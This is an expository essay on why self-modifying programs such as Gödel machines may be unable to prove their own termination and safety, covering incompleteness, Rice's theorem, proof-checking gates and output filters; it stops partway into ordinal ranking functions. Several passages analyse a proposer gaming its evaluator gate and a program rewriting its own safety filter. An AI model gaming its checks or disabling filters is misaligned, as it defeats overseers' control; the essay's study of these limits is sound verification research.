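# Why a self-modifying system may be unable to prove its own termination and safety

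## What a formal theory can and cannot prove about a program

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. Boot loaders and just-in-time compilers do this in a limited way, and more ambitious designs would let a program rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides which rewrites to make. Before such a program starts, its builders may want a guarantee that every run will end and that no step will do harm. The strongest guarantee available is a mathematical proof, but every proof depends on a set of axioms, and results in logic since the 1930s have established limits on what a given set of axioms can prove. A program may always halt and never do harm even though the axioms it uses are too weak to prove this.

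*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary problem-solving code and a proof searcher, which works through pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof. It carries out a rewrite only when the proof shows that rewriting now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. A rewrite may replace all of the code, including the proof searcher. If the proof instead had to show that the rewritten machine halts and does no harm, the Gödel machine would have to prove its own termination and safety in advance.

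According to *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), the self-improving agents built so far use executable feedback where proofs are unavailable, which means they run the changed code and check how it performs. This takes less work than a proof but, unlike a proof, doesn't cover runs that nobody tried.

### The code is data for a fixed interpreter

It is tempting to think that a program which rewrites itself escapes ordinary mathematical description, because there is no fixed text to reason about. But something underneath the program does stay fixed, namely the processor or interpreter that carries out the instructions. Take a machine with four memory cells:

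- Cell 0: subtract 1 from the number in cell 3.
- Cell 1: if cell 3 holds 0, write "halt" into cell 2.
- Cell 2: go to cell 0.
- Cell 3: a number n, at least 1.

With n = 2, the first pass lowers the number to 1, the test in cell 1 fails, and cell 2 sends the machine back to the start. The second pass lowers the number to 0, the test succeeds, and the program overwrites the instruction in cell 2 with "halt". The machine then reaches cell 2 and stops, after six steps in all. The interpreter's rule (read the current cell, carry out its instruction, move on) stayed the same even though the code changed.

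Let s(t) be the complete state of a self-modifying machine at step t, which consists of the contents of memory, including the code, and the position of the next instruction. Then s(t+1) = F(s(t)) for one fixed function F. A rewrite changes s but not F. Schmidhuber sets up the Gödel machine this way, with the state of the environment as a second input to F, and writes axioms that describe F. Under one axiom, a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle unless it overflows or a certain bit signals a jump.

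The idea goes back to Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936, a single machine that can imitate every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, its tape holds the imitated machine's program in one region and the record of that machine's successive states in another, and the universal machine copies, compares and erases symbols in both regions in the same manner. Turing also gave every machine a number of its own, which is how arithmetic gets a grip on programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the tool that Stephen Kleene built for this, a relation T(e, x, s) between three numbers. It holds when s encodes a complete, halting run of program number e on input x. Checking it for three given numbers is routine and always finishes. "Program e halts on input x" then becomes a statement of pure arithmetic:

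∃s T(e, x, s)

For a self-modifying program, let e be the number of the interpreter and let x encode the starting code and its input. The number s then encodes the whole run, including every rewrite.

So self-modification adds no new kind of computation. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* gives a method for turning a self-modifying program into one that never modifies itself. For example, an ordinary loop that ends at 0 can replace the four-cell program. The claim depends on the interpreter being general-purpose. In *On Self-Modifying Programs*, Reiter (1972) added self-modifying instructions to Ianov schemata, a much weaker model of programs. Reiter could translate the basic version back into plain schemata, but plain schemata could not express certain programs that grow as they run.

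In practice, proofs about self-modifying code are hard work. Hoare logic and type systems, two standard ways of proving things about programs, assume that the code in memory never changes, as *Certified self-modifying code* points out. Myreen (2010), in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, avoided this assumption by treating code as data that is safe to execute and the program counter as an ordinary register, and proved two small compilers correct with every step checked by computer. The model had to include the instruction cache, because the cache can lag behind memory and an x86 processor may still execute the old instruction after a rewrite. A proof that ignores the cache therefore doesn't describe the real processor. The tools are still at an early stage. Buzzetti (2026), in *Smocq*, fully verifies a toy self-modifying program but only sketches the treatment of a realistic hot patcher,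 a program that repairs other software while that software is running. Even if all these practical difficulties were removed, the limits that come from logic would remain.

### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check any alleged proof and will always finish. It can also search for a proof of a given formula by listing all the theory's proofs one after another, but there is no general method for deciding when to stop an unsuccessful search.

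The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents it, PA has seven basic axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus the scheme of induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x [φ(x) → φ(x+1)] → ∀x φ(x)

Peano arithmetic (PA) has an induction axiom for every formula φ of its language: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every natural number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given formula is one of them.

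If a program halts on a particular input, PA can prove that it does, because the proof can list the finished run step by step. If some step of a run is harmful, PA can prove that in the same way. Claims about all inputs or all steps need a general argument, often by induction. For example, the four-cell program halts in three steps when n = 1. When it starts with n + 1, one pass brings it to exactly the state in which it would have started with n. So if it halts from n, it also halts from n + 1, and by induction it halts from every n. PA can carry out this whole proof, including the part about the rewrite.

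Whether a proof deserves belief depends on the theory it comes from. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If a theory that includes elementary arithmetic proved "no step is harmful" when step 4,017 is harmful, it would be inconsistent, because the run up to that step can be written out as a proof in the theory that the step is harmful. Consistency therefore rules out false proofs of safety, but not false proofs of termination. A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever, and no finite part of the run will reveal the error. To trust proofs of halting, we need the theory to be sound at least for claims of that kind. For claims about single runs, logicians call this restricted soundness 1-consistency.

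### Gödel's two theorems

If a formal theory F is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then some sentence in the language of F is independent of F, meaning that F neither proves nor refutes it. This is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936.

The proof constructs one. Give every formula and every proof of F a number, so that "y is a proof of x" becomes a relation between numbers, which F can express and check. Gödel then showed how to build a sentence G for which F proves

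G ↔ "F does not prove G"

Suppose F proved G. F could verify that proof, so it would also prove "F proves G", and from that the negation of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since that is what G amounts to, G is true. If F is also 1-consistent, it does not prove the negation of G either. (Rosser used a more complicated sentence to get by with plain consistency.)

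G is equivalent to the claim that a particular program never stops. The program goes through the proofs in F one by one and stops if it finds a proof of G. The program never stops, but F cannot prove that it never stops.

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory F, with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, cannot prove its own consistency. The argument above, that G is unprovable if F is consistent, uses only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which F is strong enough to carry out. F therefore proves the sentence "if F is consistent, then G". *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) explains that formalising this argument inside F is the essential part of the proof. If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

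Adding the missing sentence as an axiom doesn't remove the limitation, because the enlarged theory is also a formal theory and cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the opposite sentence shows that a consistent theory can falsely prove that a program terminates. If PA is consistent, then so is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". That theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually finds one and halts, when in fact the search runs forever.

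There is one loophole, but it is of little use. Under Rosser's definition, a proof counts only if no proof with a smaller number establishes the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that F can prove itself consistent if "consistent" means that no proof *in this sense* leads to a contradiction. If F is consistent, Rosser's definition and the ordinary one give the same theorems, but F cannot prove that they do. Anyone evaluating a system's proof of its own consistency should therefore check how the system defines "proof".

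### What "from inside" means

Both theorems are about what a particular theory can prove, not what can be proved at all. Any sentence that one theory cannot prove is provable in another, such as a theory that takes the sentence as an axiom. A proof in the other theory is convincing only if there are good grounds to accept that theory, and often there are.

The gate is the automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a self-modifying program's proposed rewrites. If the gate requires proofs, it must check them in some formal theory. A guarantee is provable from inside when it can be proved in F, the theory the system itself reasons with. An engineer who looks at the program from outside can use a stronger theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters for proofs from inside because a natural argument for a rewrite is "my theory proves this rewrite safe, so it is safe", which assumes that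 the theory is right. Löb's theorem of 1955 sharpens the restriction by showing that F proves "if F proves A, then A" only when F also proves A.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine, even one with unlimited computing power, must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, for instance because its axioms are too weak. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That is reasonable if no acceptable theory contains a proof, but not if the proof is missing only from the machine's axioms, because a human with better axioms can then prove the improvement's value.

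Switching theories when one proves too weak does not free a system from Gödel's theorems if a fixed algorithm decides which theories count. Everything the gate accepts then comes from one larger body of axioms, and the theorems apply to that body as a whole as long as it is consistent. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, an informal research note, correctly notes that automated provers can work in several theories, and that a language model is not itself a formal theory to which Gödel's theorems directly apply. But if the model's rewrites must pass a proof checker, the theorems apply in the same way to the checker's theory.

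### Three ways to lack a proof

When the gate has no proof of a claim, people tend to run together three quite different explanations.

The claim may be false because the program has a bug that makes it loop forever or do the harmful thing on some input. No sound theory can prove a false claim, so the remedy is to repair the program.

The claim may also be true but independent of the theory. Gödel's artificial sentences are not the only examples. *Independent sentences of mathematical character* (Pianigiani, 2025) describes several others, including Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain number sequences always reach 0. Another starts from Ramsey's theorem, whose simplest case states that among any six people at a party, three all know each other or three are all strangers. In general, if every group of n elements from a large enough finite set of numbers is given one of k colours,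 there is a subset of at least m numbers whose groups of n all have the same colour. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves this. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed that if the subset must also have at least as many members as its smallest number, the theorem is still true, but PA cannot prove it. A corresponding program takes n, k and m and tries larger and larger sets until one is large enough. It halts on every input, but a gate that reasons in PA cannot prove that it does.

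Finally, there may be no algorithm that settles every claim of a given kind. Logicians call such a class of questions undecidable. Many also call a single independent sentence "undecidable", but here the word applies only to classes. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program halts on a given input. No algorithm solves it, because for any proposed algorithm we can build a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of the algorithm's answer.

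Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same trick to gates. They number all programs and score a program 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program with score 0. For any gate that always halts, they construct a candidate q that first runs the gate on the proposal to replace p by q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Therefore, no gate that always halts can accept every improvement and nothing else.

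But the gate halts, so q halts too, and PA can prove which output q gives by writing out the run. The problem is that no fixed procedure can be right about every candidate. Conversely, a question can be decidable even when its answer is unprovable. If a class contains only one independent sentence, a one-line program that prints the correct answer decides it, even if nobody knows which program that is.

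Undecidability and independence are connected. If a sound theory proved or refuted every claim in a class, an algorithm could decide each claim by listing the theory's proofs until it found one that proved or refuted the claim. No algorithm can do this for an undecidable class, so every sound theory leaves some claims in the class independent. We can't tell from this whether the claim a particular builder cares about is one of them.

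Arguments that combine incompleteness with undecidability can easily prove less than they seem to. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Gödel's theorem together with Rice's, which states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. The paper treats self-modification as a computable map from program numbers to program numbers, and shows that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can hold a lasting certificate. That is too strong as a claim about each individual system, because a builder only needs to certify the program at hand. For example, the four-cell program behaves differently after its rewrite (started afresh from 5, the new code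 stops at 4, whereas the old code went down to 0), and PA proves that both versions halt.

A gate can work despite undecidability by accepting only rewrites that come with a proof. Checking a proof always finishes, and if the theory is sound for the claims in question, the gate never accepts a bad rewrite, though it will reject some good ones. How many it rejects, and whether they include the rewrites that matter, depends on the strength of the theory, so independence needs closer study than undecidability.

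If a proof searcher has run for a month without finding a proof, the claim may be false, it may be independent of the theory, or its shortest proof may be longer than any the searcher has reached. It therefore makes sense to first state the claim exactly, including which program and which runs it covers, and then look for a convincing argument that it is true, in any theory. Once a builder has such an argument, they can work out which axioms it needs, check whether weaker ones would do, and compare them with the theory inside the system. It is best to choose a remedy, such as a stronger theory or a program that is easier to reason about, only after this comparison. Adding axioms just because the search failed may produce a theory that proves something false.

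## Stating the guarantee: which programs, which runs and which kind of claim

"This program is safe" is too vague for any theory to prove. A builder first has to say which programs the claim covers, which of their runs, and what must hold in each run. Small changes in wording matter because a theorem that rules out one guarantee often does not rule out a very similar one.

### One program or every program

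The most ambitious guarantee would come from a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a procedure for almost any meaning of "safe". The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, meaning which inputs it halts on and what it outputs for them, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

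To prove this, suppose some algorithm could. Programs that never halt on any input all compute the same thing, so they either all have the property or all lack it. Suppose they lack it (otherwise, swap "have" and "lack" throughout), and let g be a program that has it. Given any program M and input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and, if M halts, runs g on the input the new program was given. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same thing as g, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never halts, so it lacks the property. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

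Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a program runs. We can check whether a program halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. But open-ended questions about steps are undecidable for much the same reason as before. For example, a program that runs M on w and then wipes a disk does harm if and only if M halts on w.

Moser and colleagues make a closely related argument about gates. Their candidate q, a proposed replacement for p, is good if rejected and bad if accepted. To behave this way, q must refer to its own complete code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that it can. For any computable way f of turning programs into programs, the theorem provides a program e that computes the same thing as f(e). Let f turn each program x into one that runs the gate on the pair (p, x), then behaves badly if the gate accepts x and well if it rejects x. The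 e that the theorem provides for this f is q. A more sophisticated score wouldn't help, because the proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and ranks at least one program above another.

Moser and colleagues also consider a task that looks easier. A searcher must return one improvement whenever a given proposal generator offers one, but it doesn't have to judge every candidate, and it may read the generator's code. Their generator offers q first and then only copies of p. This time q runs the searcher on the generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on offer.

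Letting the gate toss coins and err with probability up to one third on each proposal does not help either. If the gate halts however the coins fall, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for each proposal. An ordinary program can try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least one half. That program would judge every proposal correctly, which no program can do.

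These theorems rule out a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. A gate that never accepts a non-improvement is still possible, and q can't trick it into a bad update. The gate rejects q, q outputs 1, and the only loss is a missed improvement. Moser and colleagues go further than the theorems do when they present their work as a theorem behind the folklore that "evaluator hacking", or gaming the gate, is unavoidable once the proposer can model the gate.

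Both guarantees are possible if testing is limited. Suppose the score counts only whether a program outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals with a time limit for producing each. The gate can then simulate everything and always be right. The candidate q is no longer a problem because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

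However, the gate's decisions are now correct only for the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how much this can differ from the number of tasks a program would eventually solve. Suppose there are ten tasks and six programs, p₀ to p₅. Program pᵢ solves the first i tasks at once, fails the last i, and solves the ones in between only after the time limit has passed. Each update adds a task solved in time, so the gate approves all five updates. The time-limited score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program would eventually solve falls from 10 to 5. This happens without any attempt at deception. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing again with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss here.

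### Whether an update preserves safety

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the update. Let Φ be a computable rule that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x), and suppose that what the successor computes depends only on what x computes. Consider the set of programs x for which x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that programs that never halt are unsafe and have unsafe successors, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Then some programs belong to the set and others don't, and membership depends only on what x computes. The set is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

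Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm, given a program already known to be safe, can decide whether its successor will be safe. An example in the same paper is a counterexample. In that example, "safe" means that the program halts on every input, and the update keeps the program's behaviour on input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. The successor is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every safe program. The set in the theorem is undecidable in this case only because it is hard to tell whether x was already safe.

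Other update rules do make the question hard. Suppose the rule treats the output of x on input 0 as the number of some program M. On input y, the successor runs M for y steps, loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise does what x would do. If x halts on every input, its successor does too if and only if M never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. So whether the conclusion holds depends on the update rule, which the designer chooses. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply to a rule limited to a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would then be less able to improve itself.

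The paper also argues that a verifier that halts can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so some evolving system will pass every check while misbehaving elsewhere. This argument is right about testing. If the tests after update t cover inputs 0 to t, a program that behaves well on only those inputs will pass, and the next update can make it behave well on input t + 1 before the next tests. But a proof checker reads the program's text and a proof, and a short proof by induction can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for the four-cell program that overwrites its own jump instruction.

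### Choosing programs that can be verified

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose building systems from operations already proved to have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems proved to have the property, without anyone having to decide whether an arbitrary system has it.

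Melo and colleagues' main case is halting. A feed-forward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations. If its inputs are L bits long, trying all 2^L of them would show whether the network ever produces an output that a given judge function rejects. The question is therefore decidable, although this method is far too slow for realistic L. A loop around the network can remove the guarantee of halting, because an agent that calls a language model until the model signals that it is done may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

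They also state that deciding halting makes other properties decidable, alignment in particular. That needs a stronger assumption than halting. For any program M, let Q be the program that, on input n, runs M for n steps, does something harmful if M has halted by then, and otherwise outputs 0. Q halts on every input, and PA can prove it. Yet Q is harmful on some input exactly if M halts, so safety remains undecidable even among programs that provably always halt. What makes the question decidable in the cases that Melo and colleagues discuss is the fixed input length or the fixed limit on steps. (A program that runs for at most 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input, so again there are only finitely many cases to try.)

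They also propose a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for running time, which they say guarantees that the agent eventually halts. Unlike a counter in the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals, the penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop. Whether it does stop depends on how well it maximises that utility, which would need its own proof.

The general reply to Rice's theorem is that people can still write useful software because they don't have to verify arbitrary programs. As a participant in the LessWrong discussion *design implement and verify* points out, programmers develop a program together with an understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and then trying to prove that it works. This reply is good when a person writes the program, but it is weaker for a self-modifying system, whose gate receives rewrites that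 the builder never saw, unless the gate requires the proposer to supply a proof with each one.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) estimates the benefit of such an obligation by comparing it with a gate that classifies updates as safe or unsafe from features that both kinds share to some degree. If the gate accepts an unsafe update with probability δ, it accepts a safe one with probability at most C·δ^β, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Making δ small enough to bound the total risk over many updates therefore also makes the gate accept fewer safe ones. In one setting, with a million updates and a total risk budget of 1, the best classifier would accept about 87 safe updates, while a verifier would accept roughly 500,000, or half of all updates.

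The verifier starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin m and uses a bound L on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. It accepts any update smaller than m/L. Scrivens reports that such a verifier accepted 35.2 per cent of safe updates and no unsafe ones on the language model GPT-2. L was an estimate in an experiment of that size, so the guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy. In experiments with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, Scrivens could derive L mathematically.

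### The logical form of the claim

After choosing a program, a builder must decide what to claim about it. Logicians classify claims by the "for all" and "there is" at the front, provided that everything after them is a check that always finishes. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund, 2020) sets out the full classification, but three classes are enough here. Recall that T(e, x, s) holds when s encodes a complete, halting run of program e on input x, and let Bad(x, t) hold when step t of the run on x is harmful.

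| Claim | Class | Formula | What finished or partial runs can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run halts | Σ1 | ∃s T(e, x, s) | That the claim is true |
| No step is ever harmful | Π1 | ∀x ∀t ¬Bad(x, t) | That the claim is false |
| Every run halts | Π2 | ∀x ∃s T(e, x, s) | Neither |

The safety claim is Π1 only if a finite check can recognise a harmful step. The claim "the system always recovers from a fault eventually" is Π2 because it has the form "for every fault there is a later step at which the system has recovered", even though it may sound like a safety claim.

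Adding a deadline turns termination into a kind of safety claim, namely that the program is never still running when its time is up. "Every run halts" is Π2, whereas "every run on input x halts within 2^x steps" is Π1, because for each x there is a definite number of steps to check.

The choice of runs can also change the claim's logical form. Suppose a robot reads a sensor at every step. The claim that it does no harm whatever the sensor shows is still Π1, because its behaviour up to step t depends on only t readings, and a single number can encode a finite list. The claim that it halts whatever the sensor shows is about infinite sequences of readings, which the language of PA can't refer to directly. If the sensor has only finitely many possible readings, the claim still has an arithmetical equivalent. By König's lemma, if the robot halts on every infinite sequence of readings, then there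 is some number N of steps by which it has halted on all of them. (This is also why the coin-tossing gate has only finitely many sequences of tosses to try.) The claim is therefore equivalent to "there is such an N", which is Σ1. If a reading can be any natural number, there may be no such N. For example, a robot that reads a number and counts down from it always halts but can take arbitrarily long.

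### True claims about single runs always have proofs

If a particular run halts, a proof can list its steps, so PA proves every true Σ1 claim of this kind. The University of Birmingham's *Representability and diagonalisation* relies on the fact that a theory far weaker than PA proves every true Σ1 sentence.

The proof may be too long to use. The four-cell program takes 3n steps when it starts from n. With n = 10^100, no computer could write out the run or a proof that lists it. In this case there is a much shorter proof, because PA can prove by induction that the program halts from every n and then apply the result to 10^100. When PA can't prove the general claim, a particular run may have no comparably short proof.

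Moser and colleagues show that a gate which accepts only updates with a proof must miss infinitely many genuine improvements, but it need not miss any when the current program p halts. Suppose p halts and outputs 0, so that only a program which outputs 1 scores higher. PA can prove that p outputs 0, and if a candidate outputs 1, PA can prove that too. So every genuine improvement on p has a PA proof that the gate could check. The proofs are missing only for some programs p that score 0 because they run forever, where the claim "p never halts" is Π1.

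Such a gate can accept even the candidate that is good if rejected, provided the candidate runs the gate on a fixed input, such as the candidate itself with no proof attached. The gate rejects that input, and the candidate outputs 1. The record of that run proves that the candidate is an improvement, so the proposer can then resubmit it with the proof attached. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, since it is about gates that must decide from the two programs alone.

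### A proof for each case and a proof for all cases

For a claim about infinitely many cases, "for each n, the theory proves P(n)" is weaker than "the theory proves that P(n) holds for all n". The second requires one finite proof that covers every n, while the first allows a different proof for each n, and these proofs may grow longer and have nothing in common.

Let P(n) be the claim that n is not the number of a PA proof of 0 = 1. Assuming PA is consistent, each P(n) is true, and PA can prove it by decoding n and examining the result. But the claim that P(n) holds for all n is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

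PA can even prove that it has all the separate proofs. The following argument works inside PA for any n. If n is not a proof of 0 = 1, a routine check shows this, and PA can prove the result of the check, which is P(n). If n *is* a proof of 0 = 1, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). So PA proves "for every n, PA proves P(n)", but it doesn't prove "for every n, P(n)". Deriving the second statement from the first would require the assumption that whatever PA proves is true.

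The same gap exists for termination. PA can prove that the program based on Paris and Harrington's theorem halts on each particular input, but not that it halts on every input. PA may be adequate in principle if a gate can certify each run separately, but a gate that must approve the program once, before deployment, needs a proof that it halts on every input.

### A safety claim that depends on consistency

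Termination can be easy to prove when safety isn't. Let T be the theory that the gate uses, and consider an agent that checks whether its input x is the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If so, it does something harmful and halts. Otherwise it outputs 0 and halts. T can prove that every run halts, because each run consists of one routine check and one action. But the agent is safe on all inputs if and only if T is consistent, and T can prove this equivalence. So if T is consistent, the agent is safe, but T can't prove that it is.

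A more natural design has the same problem. Suppose an agent searches through the proofs of T and carries out any action that T proves harmless. Assume that any harm would show up in a finite record and that at least one available action is harmful. If T is consistent, it has no false proofs of safety, so the agent never carries out a harmful action. If T is inconsistent, it proves every action harmless, and the agent eventually carries out the harmful one. The agent is therefore safe exactly if T is consistent, so its safety can't be proved in T.

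The Paris–Harrington program is the reverse case. If it only tests sets of numbers and prints the size of the first one that is large enough, PA can easily prove that it never wipes a disk. But PA can't prove that the program always finishes.

### Why safety axioms don't prove new functions total

For termination, a builder cannot overcome both problems by adding true safety claims to PA as axioms. The precise sense in which this fails depends on the difference between a program and the function it computes.

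A computable function is provably total in a theory T if, for at least one program that computes the function, T proves that the program halts on every input. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) stresses the words "at least one", because any such function also has programs for which T can't prove this. For example, a program could check the first x proofs in T on input x, loop forever if one of them proves 0 = 1, and otherwise output 0. This program halts on every input if and only if T is consistent, so a consistent T can't prove that it does. But it then computes the same function as the program "output 0", which T easily proves always halts. An unprovable termination claim may therefore come from an awkwardly written program, and either rewriting the program or adding the axiom "T is consistent" would solve the problem.

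If the function itself isn't provably total, adding a true Π1 axiom won't make it so. *Provably Recursive Functions and Sigma02* (Friedman, 2021) gives a short proof. Let A be a true Π1 sentence, "for every n, a(n)", where a(n) is a routine check. Suppose PA and A together prove that program e halts on every input. Program e′ takes an input x and alternates between running e on x and checking a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on. It returns e's output if e halts first, and 0 if a check fails first.

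Since A is true, no check ever fails, so e′ computes the same function as e. It remains to show that PA, without A, proves that e′ always halts. PA can reason by cases:

- If A is true, then e halts on every input, because that is what PA proved from A. So e′ halts too.
- If A is false, then some check a(n) fails, and e′ halts when it reaches that check, if it hasn't halted already.

PA doesn't need to know which case is the real one. So the function was provably total in PA all along.

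The result extends to any set of true Π1 sentences, as *On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (2021) shows in a more general setting. A proof can use only finitely many of these sentences, and a single Π1 sentence can express that they all hold. Adding every true safety claim about every program as an axiom would therefore not make any new function provably total.

Suppose that a program always halts but the function it computes is not provably total in PA. Then, for any deadline d(x) that PA can prove computable for every x, the program must miss the deadline on some input. Otherwise "the program always meets the deadline d(x)" would be a true Π1 sentence, PA with that sentence added would prove that the program always halts, and the function would be provably total in PA, contrary to the assumption. This suggests that the limits on proving termination in PA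 are related to how fast functions grow.

Freund gives a mathematical example of axioms that help prove safety but not termination. The axioms concern finite binary trees. For each property of these trees whose instances a program can list, an axiom states that there is a finite set of trees with the property such that every tree with the property contains a member of the set. With these axioms added, PA can prove that ordinary PA is consistent, and therefore that an agent is safe if it does harm only on finding a contradiction in PA. But the axioms don't let PA prove any new function total, because each has the form "there is … such that for all …", and every true sentence of that form follows from a true Π1 sentence that names a suitable example.

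The two kinds of independence also seem to differ in how often they arise. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), most of the known concrete sentences independent of PA are Π2. Freund considers the search for natural Π1 examples one of the most interesting challenges in mathematical logic. A builder who can't find a PA proof that an ordinary control program is safe should therefore suspect a bug, or a proof that is hard to find, before suspecting independence. This advice doesn't extend to agents that act on the theorems of their own theory, since their safety can depend directly on the theory's consistency.

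### A fixed filter

Safety can be proved even when almost nothing is known about the program that chooses the actions. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs after a model and applies a judge function to each output. The filter passes on any output the judge approves and replaces any other with a default output that the judge is known to approve. They require the model to halt so that there is always an output to judge.

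This requirement is unnecessary for safety alone. Suppose a program rewrites itself freely and spends its time on a Paris–Harrington search, and the interpreter releases its outputs only through the filter. PA can prove by induction on the number of steps that the judge has approved every output released so far. No outputs have been released before the first step, and each step releases either nothing or an approved output. The proof doesn't depend on what the program is computing or what its code has become. If the search never ended, the system would release nothing.

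The proof assumes that the program can't rewrite the filter. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that a safety rule holds unconditionally only if something beyond the program's write access enforces it. They show that programs in a certain self-improving class can reach any code through some sequence of rewrites, including code without the rule. But the sequences in their proof use an evaluator that approves everything, and a program with a stricter evaluator may never follow them. The four-cell program could overwrite cell 0, but PA can prove that it never does. Outside enforcement is therefore not the only option, but it makes the proof much easier because nobody has to predict the program's later versions.

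The filter also leaves the definition of harm to the judge function, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. PA proves only that the judge approved each output, so the proof doesn't rule out kinds of damage that the judge fails to detect. The filter also requires that silence be acceptable. A system that recommends investments can safely output nothing for an hour, but one that steers a car also needs a timer in the interpreter, which releases a default action if the program hasn't answered within, say, 1,000 steps. PA can then prove that every request gets an approved answer in time, even if it can't prove that the program would ever have finished. The drawback is that the timer will cut off some computations that would have ended with a better answer.

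## Proving that a self-rewriting process stops: Goodstein sequences and the hydra

A timer guarantees an answer, but it doesn't show whether the program would have finished without the timer. The usual way to prove that a program finishes is to find a quantity that decreases at every step and can't decrease forever. A function that assigns such a quantity to every state of a process is called a ranking function. In the four-cell program, the number in cell 3 is such a quantity if each pass through the code counts as one step.

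Natural numbers are not always enough to rank a program's states. Suppose a program has two counters, a and b. At each step it either lowers b by 1, or lowers a by 1 and sets b to whatever natural number a user types in, and it halts when both counters are 0. It always halts, because the user can refill b at most a times. But it has no ranking function whose values are natural numbers. If the state a = 1, b = 0 had rank r, the program would have to halt within r steps from there, but the user can make it run for r + 1 steps by typing in r.

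Ordinals supply the missing values, since the ordinal ω comes directly after all the natural numbers. The rank ω·a + b goes down at every step of this program, whatever the user types. Zankl, Winkler and Middeldorp point out in *Beyond Polynomials and Peano Arithmetic* (2014) that Alan Turing used ordinals in a termination argument in 1949. They also describe a method by Urban and Miné that automatically finds ordinal ranking functions for ordinary programs, and that needs ordinals because such programs can contain open choices.

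If a process has no outside input and halts, the number of steps it has left is a ranking function. However, we can't use that number in a proof unless we already know that the process halts. An ordinal can be more useful because we can often compute it from the current state.

### Ordinals below ε₀

After ω come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, ω·3, and much later ω², ω³, ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε₀ is the first one beyond all such towers. Every ordinal between 0 and ε₀ has exactly one Cantor normal form, which Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, gives as

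ω^α₁·k₁ + ω^α₂·k₂ + … + ω^αₙ·kₙ

The exponents get smaller from left to right, the coefficients k are positive whole numbers, and each exponent is itself an ordinal in Cantor normal form. For example, 5 is ω^0·5, because ω^0 = 1.

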